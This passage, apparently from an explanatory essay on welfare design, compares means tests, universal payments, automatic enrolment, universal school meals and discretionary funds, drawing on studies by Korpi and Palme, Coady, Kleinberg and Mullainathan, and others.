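A proxy means test is also hard for the people it affects to check. Governments keep the formulas secret because people who know them can hide assets. Colombia tried to do this, but as its formula became known, a suspicious number of households scored just below the eligibility limit. When the formula is secret, a villager left off the list has little way of knowing whether the formula or a dishonest official excluded them.

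Governments can fix part of this without paying everyone. Hanna and Olken describe an experiment in which the Indonesian government mailed identification cards to households entitled to subsidised rice in some villages. Households in those villages received 26% more of the rice than households in villages where only the village head had the list of entitled households. The rule was as complicated as before, but people now knew what they were entitled to.

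### Whether universal programmes win larger budgets

All these comparisons assume that the budget stays the same whoever gets the money. Korpi and Palme argued in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998) that it doesn't. People with middle incomes have little reason to pay for a programme that gives them nothing, so a country that targets its benefits narrowly may have a small budget and do less for the poor. Korpi and Palme supported this with data from 11 rich countries in about 1985.

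People often cite Korpi and Palme's paper in favour of universal payments, but it also argues against flat ones. It concludes that countries were less likely to reduce poverty if they concentrated on equal payments to all. The more successful countries had social insurance linked to earnings, which gave people with higher wages larger pensions. Unlike a simple payment to every resident, this design needs a long and accurate record of each person's earnings.

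Later studies have mostly weakened the finding. *The Paradox of Redistribution Revisited* (Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist, 2013) used newer data and more countries and found no robust link between targeting and redistribution. Brady and Bostic (2015) found that countries whose transfers went more to low-income households tended to spend more on transfers.

*In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) is the most detailed recent test. It uses household surveys from high-income countries between about 1980 and 2016, and separates social insurance, which is mostly pensions, from social assistance, which includes most means-tested help. The more an insurance programme favoured poorer people, the less it redistributed overall, as Korpi and Palme would predict. Coady found little sign of this in social assistance.

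Even the pension result is uncertain. It disappears when the measure counts only money that reaches the poorest fifth. It also comes from comparing different countries, which differ in many ways besides how they target benefits. When Coady followed the same countries over time, more targeted insurance was not associated with less redistribution, so the targeting itself is less likely to have been the cause.

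Some countries do fit the theory. Finland's spending on social assistance fell sharply after the end of the 1980s, while a larger share of it went to the poor. At first this increased redistribution. But spending kept falling, and by 2010 Coady's measure of the benefit from these transfers had dropped from 17.5% to 11%. This could be the process Korpi and Palme described, or the government could have cut spending for other reasons and used means tests to protect the poorest. Coady thinks only a detailed political history could show which.

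An essay in City Journal argues the opposite, that extending benefits to the middle class helps politicians on the left win votes and does little for the poor. It notes that US federal entitlement spending grew from about $1 trillion in 2000 to $4 trillion in 2025, with most of it going to the middle class. Much of that growth reflects inflation and an ageing population, so it is weak evidence about universality.

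Unless the town recovered some of the money through tax, its budget would have to more than triple before a universal payment matched the means test, even with the test's errors. A broad programme may well attract more political support, but nothing in these studies suggests that a government could count on that support to increase the budget so much.

### What simple selection rules give up

A government that keeps a means test could still make it very short, perhaps using one or two facts that are easy to look up. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved that under certain assumptions such a rule is both less fair and less accurate than it could be.

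In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, a programme has a limited number of places, and each applicant has a true score that depends on a list of features. A simple rule uses only some of those features. It groups applicants who match on them, gives everyone in a group the group's average score, and accepts groups from the highest average down until the places run out. They judge the result by its efficiency, which is the average true score of the people accepted, and its equity, which is the share of those people who come from a disadvantaged group.

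They proved that every simple rule has a more complicated alternative that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places. The proof assumes that belonging to the disadvantaged group doesn't affect anyone's score once their features are known, that the group is less well represented at higher scores, and that no two sets of people have the same average score by coincidence.

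Suppose 100 people apply for ten places on a training course, 50 from a disadvantaged area and 50 from a richer one. The course would raise weekly pay by £10 for 10 of the applicants from the disadvantaged area and 30 of those from the richer area, and would do nothing for the rest. The simplest rule is to draw names at random. The average gain per place would then be £4 a week, and about half the places would go to the disadvantaged area. A more complicated rule is to accept the ten people from the disadvantaged area who would benefit. The average gain would then be £10 a week, and all the places would go to that area.

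Their second result is that when a rule ignores which group people belong to, leaving out other information can encourage discrimination. If the office can't see who would benefit, it can still work out that the average gain is £6 in the richer area and £2 in the disadvantaged one. An office that cares only about efficiency then has a reason to prefer applicants from the richer area, which it wouldn't have if it knew each person's true gain.

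The theorem is about choosing people, so it doesn't apply to a payment that everyone gets. If the course has 100 places, the average gain is £4 and half the students come from the disadvantaged area, whatever rule the office uses to rank them. A universal payment can still be unfair in how much each person gets, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to means tests either. If the score measures need, a disadvantaged group will usually have more high scores, which reverses one of the assumptions and makes the second result more relevant. Suppose 30 of the 50 people in the disadvantaged area are in serious need, compared with 10 of the 50 in the richer area. Taking people from the disadvantaged area first would beat a random draw on both measures, so ignoring the area is again a mistake. But the ten people in serious need in the richer area would be at the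 back of the queue.

The model also assumes that the office knows every feature correctly and at no cost. A rule that uses more facts gives an office more to get wrong. In the earlier example, five hard conditions led to errors in about one case in seven. An office may therefore be unable to apply the theoretically better rule accurately enough to get the benefit.

### People who never claim

Even a perfect means test misses people who don't apply. If 40 of the town's 200 poor residents didn't apply, the other 160 could get £125 each, but the 40 would get nothing. Scheffler and colleagues report that about 15 million Americans had no health insurance in 2022 although they qualified for free or subsidised cover. About 7 million eligible people don't receive SNAP in a given year. By contrast, almost everyone who qualifies for a Social Security pension receives it.

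A small extra step can greatly reduce enrolment. Shepard and Wagner (2022) found in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* that enrolment fell by 33% when Massachusetts stopped enrolling some people in health insurance automatically. The people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and economically disadvantaged.

Automation can also make claiming benefits harder. In Indiana, IBM took over welfare applications in two-thirds of counties and processed them remotely. Wu and Meyer found in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that a year later enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in cash assistance for families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

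Some economists see an advantage in making people apply, because those who need the money least may not bother. An Indonesian experiment that Hanna and Olken describe supports this. When households had to apply for a programme, which took about three hours, recipients were about 20% poorer than when officials assessed households automatically. Better-off families expected to fail the test and stayed at home. But a complicated form is more likely than a three-hour wait to put off people who read poorly or find officials intimidating. The Massachusetts result suggests that governments should not assume that the people who drop out are those who need the money least.

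Universal payments reduce this problem without eliminating it. British parents have to claim Child Benefit, and many don't. Hanna and Olken note that many developing countries have no duplicate-free list of residents, and many people there have no bank account. Some people would still have to come forward before a government could pay them.

### Enrolling people automatically

A government could keep the means test but stop asking people to apply. With automatic enrolment, an agency searches existing records for people who qualify and enrols them unless they refuse. For example, the American programme Summer EBT, which helps families buy food during the school holidays, uses SNAP and school-meal records to find eligible children.

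Enrolling people automatically from existing records is probably the strongest alternative to a universal payment on grounds of fairness. Suppose a town's records identify 180 of its 200 poor residents and wrongly pick out 20 other people. Each person enrolled gets £100, so poor residents receive £90 on average, and nobody has to fill in a form.

The obstacles are mostly practical. Besides the mismatched rules and missing data mentioned earlier, Scheffler and colleagues heard about fragmented administration in their 28 interviews. One interviewee said changing how California renews Medicaid cover means making the same change 50 times, because the counties run their own systems. Others said states lack the money and engineers to build the software. Some politicians don't see low take-up as a problem. Several interviewees also worried that immigration authorities could use the shared data to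 find people. The researchers did not interview critics or people who receive benefits, so they may have missed other objections.

Interviewees suggested using the same definitions in several programmes, or letting someone who qualifies for one programme qualify for another without a new check. One proposed that agencies share a yes-or-no answer about each person instead of full details. This protects privacy, but an inspector at the receiving agency can't recalculate the answer.

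Automatic enrolment saves a lot of work for claimants but less for inspectors. If several programmes copy one agency's income figure, a mistake in it spreads to all of them. People who never applied may not know the rules, so they may not realise that a pay rise affects their payment and leaves them with a debt. One interviewee wanted governments to plan in advance for people they enrol by mistake.

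People the software overlooks are the hardest to find. They haven't applied, so they have no refusal to appeal, and the office has no file to audit. Auditors would have to sample from the whole population. If 2% of residents were eligible but missed, estimating that share to within half a percentage point would take a sample of about 3,000 people, most of whom would have no connection with the programme.

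Norway already pays child benefit automatically to most parents, using its national population register. The benefit has simple rules, so it is a good test of whether simplicity is enough. In *Digitization or equality*, Larsson (2020) examined the parents the system leaves out. In *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, Larsson and Haldar (2021) report that many parents don't get the benefit automatically, although the register has enough data to handle most cases.

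Larsson and Haldar think governments face a conflict between three aims. An automatic system should pay the right people, include everyone, and leave the government free to choose its welfare policy regardless of what the register records. An office that pays only when the register clearly shows eligibility will avoid wrong payments, but parents with unusual records will have to apply. It could include them by paying on weaker evidence, but it would then make more errors. The government could instead change the eligibility rules to fit the register, but then the database would shape the policy.

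An inspector should check who has to apply, as well as whether the automatic payments are correct. Parents who have recently arrived in the country or who live apart seem likely to have incomplete records, and some of them may also find applying harder than most people do. A system can get every automatic payment right and still leave most of the applications to people who are less able to complete them.

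### Free meals for every pupil

Universality reduces errors in American school meals, but people still disagree about whether it is fair. As the earlier comparison showed, eligibility errors are rarer in schools that give free meals to everyone under the Community Eligibility Provision. Butcher and Menon (2019) still argue that Congress should abolish the provision in *Returning to the Intent of Government School Meals*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

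They say the programme was meant for children in need, and that the provision reduces errors by no longer counting a free meal for a better-off child as an error. Supporters of the provision estimated that at least 65% of pupils in a typical qualifying school would have been eligible for free or cheaper meals under the income test, so up to 35% might not have been.

Butcher and Menon also object to how districts could combine schools to meet the threshold for free meals, which at the time was 40% of pupils identified as poor from existing records. In their example, a district has four schools with 1,000 pupils each. Two have 800 identified pupils each and the other two have none. Together they reach exactly 40%, so all 4,000 children can eat free, including those in the two schools with no identified pupils.

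The federal cost rises less than this suggests. If every child eats, the government pays its highest rate for 64% of the meals, or 2,560 a day. If only the two poorer schools took part, it would pay that rate for 2,000 meals. The combined district feeds 2,000 more children free, but gets the highest rate for only 560 more meals and has to cover much of the remaining cost from other sources.

Supporters reply that universal meals remove paperwork, reach children whose parents never applied, and end the embarrassment of pupils who can't pay. Some schools had thrown away a child's lunch at the till because the family owed money. Butcher and Menon think schools should settle debts with parents outside the cafeteria. They point to Denver, where donors paid off $13,000 of meal debt and the district stopped collecting from families. A year later, families owed $350,000. Denver's experience is a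 fair warning about forgiving debts, but it also shows that charging some families leaves schools with debts to collect, a job they don't have if meals are free for all.

An early government evaluation found that the provision raised the number of pupils eating lunch by about 5% and breakfast by about 9%. Knowing how many of the new participants were poor children who had previously missed out would do most to settle the argument, but the evaluation did not report their family incomes.

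Butcher and Menon would keep matching individual children to benefit records and ask other families to apply. This would preserve much of the gain in accuracy and direct more of the money to poor children, but poor families who receive no other help would still need to fill in a form. The case for feeding everyone is strongest in the poorest schools. Feeding everyone adds about 11% to the number of free meals in a school where 90% of pupils would qualify anyway, compared with 150% in a school where 40% would.

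### People with unusual needs

A flat payment is also too small for some people. Someone whose home has flooded, or who needs a special diet, may need far more than others with the same income. The usual solution is to add a small discretionary fund to the universal payment.

Suppose 20 of the town's 1,000 residents each need an extra £200. Setting aside £4,000 for them reduces everyone's flat payment from £20 to £16. If 60 people apply and each decision takes three hours, officials spend 180 hours deciding claims, and the other 940 residents do not have to prove their need.

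This works only if the flat payment is enough for most people. If £16 leaves all 200 poor residents short of food, they may all apply to the fund. Officials would then need 600 hours, and the fund would become a means test with vaguer rules. A government that cuts the universal payment to save money could easily cause this without intending to.

The fund also brings back problems that the universal payment was meant to avoid. People have to know it exists and ask for help, and officials may treat similar cases differently. If the fund has a fixed budget, an application may fail in March that would have succeeded in May. If the same kind of emergency keeps occurring, the government can write a rule that pays a fixed grant for it, which makes decisions more consistent but adds another condition to check.

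A discretionary fund suits rare and temporary needs. It is a poor way to support someone who needs help washing and dressing every day, because that person needs to know the money will still be there next year. Such needs are also too common and expensive for a small fund, as the size of Australia's disability scheme shows. People with such needs need a separate legal entitlement, and somebody has to assess how much help each person needs.
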